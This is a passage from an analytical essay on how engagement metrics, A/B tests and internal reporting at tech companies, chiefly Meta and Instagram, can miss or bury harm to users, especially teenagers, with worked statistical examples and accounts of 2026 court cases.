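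Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that companies already hold back rewards for this reason. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A strong bonus could have led those managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they didn't own. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since owners and employees differ in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable tasks to one employee and the rest to another. A product company could do this by employing user researchers whose pay doesn't depend on usage.

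### A watch that tells its wearer about the walk

Goals, experiments and promotions can make a product worse even if nobody on the team wants that. In *My Fitbit Buzzed and I Understood Enshittification*, the programmer Kent Beck describes a fitness watch that began to buzz during walks with the message "It looks like you're exercising." Beck already knew he was exercising, and he spent the rest of the walk imagining how somebody at Fitbit had come to add the message.

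In Beck's reconstruction, a product owner has to ship a watch feature that detects exercise automatically. The feature is useful, but if it works silently, the company has no record that anybody values it. The product owner adds a notification, and the company can count each look at it as engagement. When people complain, the team adds a setting to turn the notification off but leaves the notification on by default, because turning it off would lower the engagement figures. Beck found the setting three menus deep and expects most people never will. "Each step is locally rational," Beck writes, and the result is a watch that interrupts people to tell them what they are doing.

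Beck was guessing from outside the company, and there are more innocent explanations. Some wearers may want to know that the watch has started recording. In his account, though, the company added the notification partly to make the feature measurable, so it changed the product to get a number before anyone tried to raise that number. Discussions of bad metrics often miss this step.

In INFORMS's *Beware the Metric Trap* (2025), Lenard Lim describes a similar case from inside a team whose main metric was the number of invitations users sent. One test filled in email addresses automatically, and others added nudges that Lim says came close to manipulation. The team met its goal for invitations, but activation did not improve and some users were annoyed. Lim's remedy was to count only referrals that became active users.

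Beck doubts that better counting solves the problem. In many messaging apps, the call button sits where a thumb can hit it by accident, and a team with a target for calls started has no reason to move it. The company could subtract calls that people hang up immediately, but Beck expects the team to find a way around that. Beck's doubt seems too pessimistic for Lim's case, where the corrected metric would at least have made the automatic email addresses worthless to the team.

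### What an average leaves out

Suppose people visit an app five times a week on average. A change makes 1 percent of them double their use compulsively and does nothing to the rest. If the people in that 1 percent were average users before, the new mean is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05

Suppose an app has ten million users who each make five visits in a given period. If a change to the app leads 100,000 of them to visit twice as often, against their own better judgement, the mean rises from 5.00 to 5.05 and the team records a 1 percent success. It would record the same success if everyone found the app slightly more useful and visited 1 percent more often.

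Suppose the test has 100,000 people in each group, and the number of visits per person follows a Poisson distribution, as random arrivals do. The increase of 0.05 is then about five times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between the groups), so the team can be practically certain it is real.

Suppose the company also runs a satisfaction survey on a five-point scale, and 2 percent of users answer it. The 1,000 people whose use has doubled drop from 4 points to 2, but only about 20 of them are among the 2,000 in their group who answer, so the group's average falls by 0.02 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, that is less than two thirds of a standard error, and the team would reasonably dismiss it as noise. The test detects the gain in visits that these people account for but not their loss of satisfaction.

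Real companies have this difficulty with surveys. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Facebook document from 2020 that found measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". They also warn that an average change of 1 percent may be a 10 percent change for a tenth of users. The workshop's participants disagreed about how often this happens. Several platforms frequently saw effects differ widely between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, while other participants thought that most changes affected most groups about equally.

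Breaking an average down by group can reveal harm when the people harmed share a trait that the company records. Lim's article for INFORMS describes a large technology company that tracked average delivery time while it expanded into smaller markets. Customers there got worse service, but the average still looked great. A breakdown by region would have exposed the problem. It would not reveal compulsive users if they were scattered across every region, and a breakdown by age would also miss them if they were spread across every age group.

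The distribution of visits could give the team a clue about who is visiting more. Under the same random model, the share of people who make ten or more visits in a week rises from 3.2 to 3.7 percent if 1 percent of users double their use, but only to 3.4 percent if everyone visits slightly more. The team still couldn't tell from the logs whether the heavy users have exams coming up or can't put the phone down.

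### Gains that arrive before the costs

Some changes help a metric at once and damage it slowly, as people get tired of them. If a is the immediate effect, b is the slow effect once it is complete, and h is the number of days it takes for half of b to appear, then the effect after t days is

effect(t) = a + b · (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Take a new alert that immediately raises visits by 3 percent, and eventually lowers them by 5 percent as people lose patience with the app. Let half of that loss appear within 30 days:

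| Days since launch | Effect on visits |
|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0% |
| 14 | +1.6% |
| 40 | 0.0% |
| 90 | −1.4% |
| Eventually | −2.0% |

A team that stops its test after two weeks will launch the alert. The figures are made up, but the 30 days are realistic for some products. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to reach half its final effect on daily users.

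Google studied a slow effect of this kind in its search advertising. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which the company calls "ads blindness". This is hard to measure because a page with more ads gets more ad clicks straight away, and small shifts in that direct effect, from the season or other changes to the system, can obscure the gradual change in people's habits.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated the immediate effect of different ads on clicking from the effect of what users learn over time. They showed different ads to two groups, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicking after that had to come from what users had learned during the three months. To measure this learning before the end, they also picked a fresh random set of users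 each day, who normally saw the ordinary ads, and gave them the new ads for that day only. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group but hadn't had weeks to get used to them, so the difference in clicking between the two groups showed how much the long-term group's behavior had changed through learning so far.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following the formula above. It rose if the ads they had already seen were good and fell if they were bad, judged by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this. It later cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business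 benefited. The blog glinden (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that chasing quick revenue is the easy choice but can do damage later if users have a worse experience.

LinkedIn has faced the same trade-off. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to track how members' behaviour changes over time when they see different ads.

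People react less to ads on some platforms than on others. In an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82 percent of the ads raised time on the platform by only 6 percent. They conclude that users are highly insensitive to the number of ads. But users may dislike the ads and stay for their friends, in which case time spent is a poor measure of their dislike.

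Sigerson and colleagues summarise an experiment, lasting more than a year, in which Facebook sent one group of users only relevant notifications. At first the group spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year it was spending more. A team with a two-week test and a target for time spent would have dropped the change.

Instagram later sent fewer notifications too. Meta (2022) described a system that picks the notifications most likely to change what a person does, instead of those the person is most likely to click. Someone who was about to open Instagram anyway doesn't need an alert, even if they would have tapped it. Meta reported that it sent substantially fewer notifications without any decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes another large cut, which came with a higher click rate. That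 is weaker evidence than the 2022 engagement result, because the click rate can rise just from no longer sending notifications that people ignored.

These cases may not be typical. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought that a short-run gain rarely turns into a long-run loss, and that such reversals get disproportionate publicity because they are interesting. Researchers at Netflix found that in 200 of its tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But at that rate, a company that ran 10,000 tests a year and decided after two weeks would make 500 decisions that two months of data would have changed.

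Reversals are more common in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive selling in games, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. Microsoft once deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, worse. Users put more effort into rewording their searches, which a company could easily have mistaken for greater interest, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

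Companies also look for early measurements that predict later ones, but a team with a target can make the prediction unreliable. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement after 7 days and engagement after 60. A team could then send a notification every 7 days, which would raise the early figure but might not raise the later one.

Longer tests catch features that annoy people, because annoyed people eventually use the product less. But a feature that forms a compulsive habit can look better the longer the test runs. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who had cut back for a few weeks kept using the apps less afterwards. If heavier use also builds habits, a year-long test of a compulsive feature would show a larger gain than a two-week test, and the team would feel even surer that it had done well.

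### When teams watch dashboards instead of people

GoPractice, a company that sells courses in product management, asked five product managers at well-known companies why people in their job lose sight of users. Ammro Hussein of Instagram said that managers get caught up in daily or weekly progress updates and stop going out to talk to anyone, until "the only voice left is the metric movement". Keshav Sharma of Salesforce said that product teams stop paying for user research, usually with the excuse that it is too expensive or takes too long. Sharma also blamed leaders who chase figures to please investors, because their staff then chase the same figures.

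Paola Reyes, who works on payments at the online retailer Zalando, gave the example of a form that some people abandon when it asks for a piece of personal data. The conversion rate shows how many leave, but Reyes learned only from interviews and prototype tests whether people felt unsafe giving the information, and why. A team that had only the rate might have made the button bigger without addressing people's reasons for leaving.

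Neeraj Mishra of Google described an online shop that had found a strong correlation between active users and revenue, so the team ran campaigns to bring in more active users. The number of active users rose, but revenue barely changed. Most of the new users were students and people early in their careers who bought only what was on sale. This was a causal failure of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The team noticed it because it could also check revenue, but a team that raises engagement in ways that harm its users may have no second measure to check.

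Five interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and a company that sells training has a reason to publicise mistakes that training might prevent. But in all the accounts, teams stop listening to users without deciding to. The dashboard updates every morning without extra work, while somebody has to arrange a user interview, so a busy team puts it off.

### The case for testing opinions

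Defenders of A/B tests can reply that without them, managers would do what they liked. Hussein describes companies where the founders have a vision and the product team carries it out, so the team's main customer is the founder rather than the user. A test gives users a kind of veto over that vision. If the founder's favourite design makes it harder to hand in homework, students will abandon it, and the team can show the founder how many did.

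Experienced people are also often wrong about their own products. Google needed long experiments to learn that "More ads equals more money" was wrong, although it had sounded like common sense. Beck would replace some tests with principles, such as "Don't interrupt the user unless they explicitly asked you to." Somebody has to defend such a rule even when breaking it would improve the metrics, and Beck accepts that this will feel arbitrary. But a rule that nobody has to justify can protect a bad idea as easily as a good one. Beck's rule, for example, would block reminders that some people are glad to get even though they never asked for them.

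Talking to users wouldn't reliably uncover a rare harm either. If a change hurts 1 percent of people, a team that interviews 12 users at random has an 11 percent chance of meeting at least one of them. With 100 interviews, the chance rises to 63 percent. A test on 200,000 people includes many of them, and it can detect the harm if the company measures something the harm affects.

The choice of main outcome limits how much protection a test gives, because the test can show that a manager is wrong only about what it measures. A manager who believes that streaks are good for students, and tests them by counting how many students open the app, will get a positive result and may take it as proof. If the main outcome had been homework handed in, the same experiment would have given the manager no reason to launch streaks.

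## How user harm goes uncounted and unreported inside a company

To test a feature for harm, a team needs a way to count harm. Social media companies can count user complaints, estimate how much of what people see breaks the platform's rules, or survey users about what has happened to them. These methods can give figures that differ by a factor of thousands for the same platform in the same week.

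### Reports, prevalence metrics and surveys

User reports are complaints submitted through a form in the product, usually about one post, message or account. They are easy to collect and identify the item for reviewers. But an upset user has to find the form, see an option that fits and believe that sending it will help, so the number of reports depends partly on the form.

Arturo Béjar, who led safety work at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, told a US Senate subcommittee how his team had changed the site's form for reporting bullying (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). At first, only 11 percent of the 13- and 14-year-olds who opened the form completed it. With help from teenagers, his team rewrote it to ask users what was happening, what they felt and how strongly. The final version had more steps, but 82 percent completed it. If equal numbers of teenagers had opened the two versions,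 completed reports would have risen more than sevenfold without any change in bullying.

A prevalence metric is the share of content views that go to material that breaks the platform's written rules. A company can estimate it by having reviewers check a random sample of views. This finds rule-breaking posts that nobody reported, including some that viewers enjoyed. The metric leaves out anything the rules allow, however much it upsets people.

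Prevalence also counts views instead of people, which makes the figure small. Suppose every user sees 2,000 items a week, and 13 percent of users each receive one sexual message that breaks a rule. Among 100 users, that is 13 views of such messages out of 200,000, so prevalence is 0.0065 percent even though 13 percent of users received one.

In an experience survey, a sample of users describe what happened to them and how it affected them. The survey can pick up distress that nobody reported and whose cause broke no rule, but it relies on people's memory and willingness to answer.

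| Method | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Complaints that people complete | People who can't find the form or don't expect it to help |
| Prevalence metric | Views of material that breaks a rule | Distressing material that the rules allow |
| Experience survey | People who say something happened to them | People who don't answer, don't remember or have left the platform |

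In September 2021, Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted on Instagram about cars, and somebody commented, "Get back to the kitchen." Béjar described this in an email to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), a set of company papers with Béjar's notes, includes the email. The comment upset her deeply but came nowhere near breaking a rule, so a prevalence metric would leave it out. If she reported it, reviewers would probably reject the complaint. A survey would count it, provided she was in the sample.

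### A survey of bad experiences

Béjar left Facebook in 2015. From the age of 14, his daughter and her friends repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances and harassment on social media. When he returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, he found that almost all the tools his group had built for teenagers were gone. According to Béjar, nobody on the new team knew about the earlier work.

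The company already ran a survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), but it focused on experiences that broke the company's rules. In November 2020, Béjar and his colleagues proposed measuring all kinds of bad experiences and setting formal goals for reducing them. Instagram did not adopt all their recommendations but gave them more resources, and they built the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

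Slides by Instagram (2024), which date from 2021 and later became a court exhibit, explain how the survey worked. Between June 27 and July 8, 2021, researchers questioned a random sample of users. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, puts the number at almost 240,000. The survey covered 22 problems, and each person answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all.

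Instagram also gave the survey to a holdout group of users who had not received the changes its well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Users who had received the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about how Instagram used their data. The slides list no other significant differences. So Instagram had a working method for testing how half a year of safety work affected users' experiences.

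Over the previous week, 51.6 percent of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The figure was 54.1 percent for users aged 13 to 15 and 31.2 percent for those aged 45 and over. The list included app crashes, too many ads and too few people seeing one's posts, so these are not rates of serious harm. But respondents were each asked about only five of the 22 problems, so the share who had experienced any of the 22 must have been higher.

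The first figures for younger teenagers were wrong. Company researchers had given Béjar a table that covered only people who had already reported a bad experience, and he put its percentages in his email to Zuckerberg as if they applied to everyone of that age. The researchers later lowered the weekly figure for unwanted sexual advances from 24.4 percent to 13 percent. This fits the rest of the survey. If 54.1 percent of the age group had some bad experience, and 24.4 percent of those had received an unwanted advance, then

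0.541 × 24.4% = 13.2%

The figures for bullying and for negative comparison, which means feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, were also too high. The slides break down the corrected ones by sex:

| Users aged 13 to 15, in the past week | First figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Felt worse because of others' posts | 39.4% | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |
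| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | 8.6% of girls, 14.4% of boys |

Even after the correction, about one in eight of the youngest users said they had received an unwanted sexual advance within a week.

Engagement metrics would be a poor way to discover unwanted advances. Across all ages, 93.8 percent of these advances came from strangers, and most people who received one said it came through private messages. Yet of all 22 problems, unwanted advances and contact from fake accounts were the least likely to discourage people from posting. Impersonation, upload problems and trouble getting into an account discouraged them most. A team that tracked only how much people posted would notice upload problems long before it noticed strangers making unwanted advances to 14-year-olds.

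### From 510,000 bad experiences to 102 removals

Béjar told Zuckerberg that 51 percent of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience in a week, that 1 percent of those people reported it, and that 2 percent of those who reported it got the content taken down. For a million users, this gives

1,000,000 × 0.51 = 510,000 people with a bad experience

510,000 × 0.01 = 5,100 people who report it

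5,100 × 0.02 = 102 people who get the content removed

So one in 5,000 people who had a bad experience got the content removed. A manager who looks only at the reporting system sees that about half a percent of users complain and that reviewers reject 98 percent of the complaints, but doesn't see the 510,000 people who had bad experiences. The manager could naturally conclude that few people have problems and that most of those who complain are mistaken.

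The email gives no source for the 1 percent and 2 percent figures. The 510,000 also include people who had no post to report because their only trouble was a crash or too many ads. But even if that was true of nine tenths of the 510,000, 51,000 people would still have had something to report. If all 5,100 reports came from them, nine in ten would not have reported anything.

People don't always need removal. The most common response to a bad experience in the survey was to block or mute the account, and for many people that may have been enough. But blocking or muting does little for the next person the account contacts. Béjar once asked his daughter why boys kept sending her pictures of their penises, and she replied that they had no reason to stop if the worst that happened was getting blocked.

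### Distress that breaks no rule

Béjar writes that during his first period at Facebook, well over 90 percent of the problems people reported did not break company policy. Half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense involved content that looked harmless to an outsider. For example, a photograph of a party can hurt a friend who wasn't invited.

Platforms write their rules so that thousands of reviewers can apply them consistently to strangers' posts. The rules therefore mostly describe content, whereas distress often depends on who sent it, to whom and how many times. Stricter rules would not solve this, because if Instagram banned every remark that could hurt somebody, it would delete many jokes between friends. Béjar similarly warned Zuckerberg that tougher enforcement could remove too much and that the line was extremely hard to draw. Facebook's research had also found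 that 90 percent of people whose posts were reported said they had not meant to upset anyone. Some were presumably making excuses, but punishment is a poor response to people who meant no harm.

This limits what a team can achieve by lowering prevalence. Suppose 8 percent of bad experiences involve content that breaks a rule. If the team halves how much of that content people see, its metric improves by 50 percent, but bad experiences fall by only about 4 percent. The 8 percent is hypothetical. Béjar wrote that nobody at the company knew what share of the content people experienced as harassment or racism broke the rules, and he asked Zuckerberg to fund work to find out.

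The company had some earlier evidence that the gap mattered. In a presentation using data from 2018, Facebook's researchers reported that two in five users had an experience they considered bad in any given week. They also reported that users rated borderline content, which comes close to breaking a rule, just as harmful as content that broke one.

Senior middle managers resisted the survey, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*, a November 2023 Wall Street Journal article. Béjar said that people who had built their careers on small improvements in prevalence did not want to hear that the approach wasn't working. One would expect this resistance under the incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because a manager whose reviews depend on one measure of safety stands to lose if the company starts to judge safety by another.

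### Meta's answer and the limits of self-report

Meta, called Facebook until late 2021, rejected this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal it was "absurd" to suggest that the company had only begun such surveys in 2019, or that the surveys conflicted with prevalence metrics. Stone said Meta had acted on both and was still working on both. He also pointed to research showing that teenagers face similar harassment offline.

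The company's own documents support part of this answer. They show that TRIPS was running before BEEF and that its internal guide had a page for teams that wanted to use its results as a goal. But the survey's existence doesn't show how much its results influenced the company's decisions. Béjar says that the figures senior managers gave the public greatly understated how often users experienced harm, and that by 2023 Meta had still not set a goal for reducing those experiences.

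Surveys have weaknesses that could reasonably worry a company. The question about unwanted sexual advances did not define them, so one teenager might count a clumsy compliment and another only an explicit demand. The bullying question included being insulted or disrespected, so it covered both a rude reply and a campaign of threats.

People also misplace events in time. Someone who received a disturbing message three weeks ago may report it when asked about the last seven days because it was important. According to the TRIPS guide, its researchers offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" to reduce this error. BEEF used the same options.

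People who answer the survey may differ from those who don't. If teenagers who had received an unwanted advance were twice as likely as others to take part, a survey result of 13 percent would mean a true rate of about 7 percent. A sample of 240,000 makes chance errors very small but doesn't correct this bias. The survey asked for age last, so the researchers knew it for only 67.5 percent of respondents.

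A rate of 7 percent a week would still be one teenager in 14. The survey's weaknesses make it unreliable for small comparisons, but they can't plausibly account for all of its main finding. A company can also reduce these weaknesses by repeating the same questions every few months and watching for changes, as the BEEF team planned to do.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Researchers' findings have to reach somebody who can change the product, and much of the loss along the way can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a finding has to pass through four people to reach the chief executive, and each passes on 90 percent of good news but only 60 percent of bad news, because bad news needs more checking or would spoil a short meeting. The chief executive then hears about 66 percent of the good news and 13 percent of the bad.

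Companies also forget what they have learned about harm. The team that Béjar joined in 2019 didn't know what Facebook had learned about teenagers four years earlier. Béjar writes in his notes on the documents that, as he understands it, the company in 2023 cut about half of the Facebook research team that did this kind of work.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, by highlighting harm. After leaked slides about Instagram and teenagers caused an outcry, Facebook replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that the slides highlighted the worst results because the research was meant to find things to improve. This is a fair warning against reading internal research without its context, but it also means that the company had commissioned slides showing its managers where the problems were.

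Deliberate concealment requires someone who knows of a finding and acts to keep others from learning it. The reason that person gives is often the best evidence of it. Omitting a figure because it would cause trouble if it were right is much closer to concealment than omitting it because it may be wrong, which is ordinary caution.

Béjar's finding did reach the top of the company. He emailed Zuckerberg on October 5, 2021, copying three other executives, including Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. By his account, Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, sympathised but proposed no action, Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar also says he could post a version for other staff only after removing all the survey data, so he described teenagers receiving unwanted advances as a hypothetical problem. His colleagues could read the proposed remedies but not learn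 how common the problem was.

Béjar became more critical of the executives over time. In his 2021 email to Zuckerberg, he said he believed the leadership cared deeply about users, but in 2023 he told the Senate that they had known about the harm and chosen not to deal with it. He had an obvious reason to be polite in 2021, and by 2023 he had waited two years without a result. In August 2026, he testified in a trial brought against Meta by several US states, saying that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*. His inside knowledge makes him a valuable witness on the survey, but he can't know every reason why executives didn't act on it.

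### What staff showed Adam Mosseri

A week after Béjar began testifying, a lawyer for the states asked Mosseri about messages between Instagram employees who were preparing a presentation for him about the problematic content teenagers see on the app. According to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), the messages mentioned advice from Meta's lawyers to restrict the data Mosseri would see, in order to limit his "litigation exposure".

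Mosseri said he had not known about the exchange (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*), and that it "makes sense" for the people who write such a document to want it to be accurate. He also denied that Meta had concealed findings about its safety tools for teenagers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Instagram CEO Denies Suppressing Teen Safety Data In Meta Trial*).

The messages are evidence that employees believed they had received this advice. They are weaker evidence of what the lawyers said, and they don't establish which figures, if any, the employees then left out. But Mosseri's explanation, a concern for accuracy, fits the quoted phrase "litigation exposure" badly. The phrase is about what could happen to him in court if he had seen a figure, whereas a team concerned about accuracy would check the figure or add a warning to it.

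If employees did follow such advice, the person with the most power to change Instagram would have made decisions with less information than the people preparing his slides had, and he could have testified honestly that he didn't know. Mosseri's denial and the states' suspicion could therefore both be correct.

### Project Mercury

In a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury, Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to find out what happens when people deactivate Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The documents became public in a lawsuit by American school districts.

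In their filing, the school districts say that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the study's results, and internally dismissed them as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. They also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew, according to Legal Reader. Meta says it stopped the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*, which also reports that one employee privately insisted the evidence was valid.

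The objection about media coverage has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it makes people depressed may expect to feel better and then say they do. But every deactivation study has this difficulty, including the one Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2020 election, which also found a slight improvement in people who left Facebook. The direction of Mercury's result is therefore believable, though the effect may have been small.

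The election experiment, which Meta staff helped to run, is evidence that Meta didn't bury all research of this kind, but Meta had given up the power to block that study. If Mercury's methods were flawed, Meta could have published the study with a warning or repeated it with better methods. Doing neither would be reasonable for one weak study, but troubling if Meta did the same whenever a result was unwelcome. The documents about Mercury alone are not enough to establish whether there was such a pattern.

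### The documents unsealed in October 2026

More evidence about Meta's attitude to research appeared in autumn 2026. Meta had argued that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected a set of internal discussions because lawyers had received copies. A judge disagreed, according to *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026). Cailin O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, studies how technology companies influence science and is a firm critic of Meta.

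In a second post, *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026), O'Connor quotes Meta researchers who were planning a long-term study of young people's social and emotional lives with the University of Chicago. One wrote that "Legal is trying to block or redesign" it. The researchers then asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that asked only about social support and positive outcomes, or one that followed people over time but wasn't specifically about using Facebook or Instagram. They also asked whether they had understood correctly that the lawyers would not approve a long-term study of any kind.

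A study's design affects what researchers can discover. If they question the same teenagers every few months, they can check whether heavier use tends to come before low mood or after it, which a single survey can't show. A questionnaire that asks only whether Instagram helps people feel supported can't identify users who feel lonely because of the app, however many people fill it in.

O'Connor concludes that the lawyers feared what the research might find. This is plausible, and Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* also describes Meta as having rebuffed internal efforts to study teenagers' health. Still, the quoted messages give the researchers' side, and lawyers might also object to a study of minors over privacy or consent. Those concerns don't easily explain the question about including only positive outcomes, since a questionnaire about support also collects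 personal data from teenagers. But frustrated researchers asked that question, and O'Connor does not quote the lawyers' answer.

Other documents, described in O'Connor's first post, cover plans to have the National Academies of Sciences assess social media and young people's mental health. Meta would "get credit" for proposing the work and could "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If that failed, Meta would work with another group and make sure it did not evaluate product features. Parents and regulators would then have had a respectable scientific report that omitted product features, the part of the problem Meta could most easily change.

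Minutes from March 2023 show that Meta staff discussed how to turn academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to a decline in young people's mental health. It is unclear whether Meta acted on these ideas, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026). *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) reports that Candice Odgers and Andrew Gelman, academics who have disputed such claims or were drawn into the coverage, say that Meta never approached them about the matter. Heer adds that Haidt's research may be weaker than he believes, and that the minutes will make honest criticism of it look suspicious.

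At the opening of the August trial, lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). That accusation is a poor fit for a dispute over a study that has not yet taken place, because there is no finding to cover up. Such a dispute can leave executives just as ignorant as a cover-up would, but it is much harder to prove because nobody can produce the missing result in court.

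Lawsuits have revealed surveys and messages that Meta had kept private, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to discourage further surveys. A written finding that one in eight young teenagers received a sexual advance in the past week can become evidence that the company knew about the harm. Counting daily active users carries no such legal risk, so a company can keep doing it.

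## Teenagers on Instagram and Facebook: targets, safeguards and court cases

In 2026 Meta faced trials in New Mexico, Los Angeles and Oakland over its young users. Jurors in Los Angeles saw some of the company's engagement targets.

### Goals for time spent

Zuckerberg testified in February in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12 percent in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). After writing that email, Zuckerberg told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend". In court he said that Meta used to have goals for time but had deliberately moved away from them, as Huamani and Ortutay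 (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*. He did not give a precise date for the change, saying only that "at some point" he decided against such goals and that the company "focused on utility and value instead", according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026).

Lanier then turned to a 2022 document that listed "milestones" for Instagram and projected that average daily use would grow from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. That is a 15 percent rise over three years, much slower than 12 percent in one year, and it covers users of all ages. In another document, the local news station KQ2 reported, Mosseri wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing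 against its competitors.

Zuckerberg's statement to Congress could be literally true even so. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a company's goals from those of its teams, and a chief executive can stop giving teams a target for time spent while still forecasting it and comparing it with TikTok's. Staff would still know which way their leaders wanted the number to move. According to Ortutay's *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026), Béjar testified in Oakland that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used those products and for how long. He left in 2021, so he can't say how Meta rated its staff when it wrote the milestones.

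The evidence of goals specifically for teenagers is less complete. Particle.news' *Court Docs Show Instagram Tracked Rising Use, Prioritized Teens*, a summary of press coverage, mentions internal emails that named "total teen time spent" as a goal and teenagers as a top priority in 2017. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued before the Oakland trial, cites an email in which Meta's chief financial officer asked for updates on goals related to teenagers, including one for millions of teenage users.

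Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that teenagers bring in less than 1 percent of Meta's advertising revenue. But a company may also want teenagers because they could remain users for decades. According to Particle.news, a 2018 document identified preteens as the American age group with the highest retention.

Zuckerberg also defended time spent as a measure of value, citing his "basic assumption" that if something is valuable, people will use it more. Lanier asked whether addiction could also make people use something more. Zuckerberg agreed that it could, but did not think this applied to Instagram, the Daily Journal reported.

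Time spent can't show whether use is harmful, but Meta's researchers also studied "problematic use", meaning that people felt they lacked control over their use and that it was harming their lives. *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which Moira Burke and other Meta researchers surveyed 20,000 American users and linked their answers to records of their activity on the platform. People with problematic use had 15 more sessions a day than others, and almost two more hours of overnight use a month. Meta's estimates of how many users had severe problems ranged from 3 to 12 percent, depending on the questions and the people surveyed. Problematic use was most common among teenagers and young adults. Zuckerberg agreed in a deposition that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users.

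Burke's study shows how a company can learn more than it could from its logs alone by asking people about their use and then checking which patterns go with a loss of control. An average hides the people who have trouble controlling their use. An average of 46 minutes a day comes to 23 hours over 30 days, but according to a Meta document from 2021, the heaviest 0.1 percent of monthly users each spent more than 127 hours.

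Outsiders have had trouble getting reliable figures on time spent. In February 2026 a judge ordered Meta to hand over updated data, after the states suing it argued that it had skewed the earlier figures downward (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*).

### A reminder that few teenagers turned on

Instagram introduced Take a Break in December 2021. People who turned it on chose a length of time, such as 20 minutes, and saw a message suggesting a break after scrolling for that long. Mosseri announced the feature in a blog post the day before he testified to Congress about young people and social media. He wrote that once teenagers had set the reminders, "more than 90 per cent of them keep them on", according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, but he did not say how many teenagers had set them.

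George Volichenko, a data scientist, joined Instagram's mental well-being team in April 2022, and one of his first tasks was to find out. Christakis, citing Volichenko's deposition, reports that 0.18 percent of teenage users activated the feature in the first half of that year. For 100,000 teenagers, that means

100,000 × 0.0018 = 180 who turn it on
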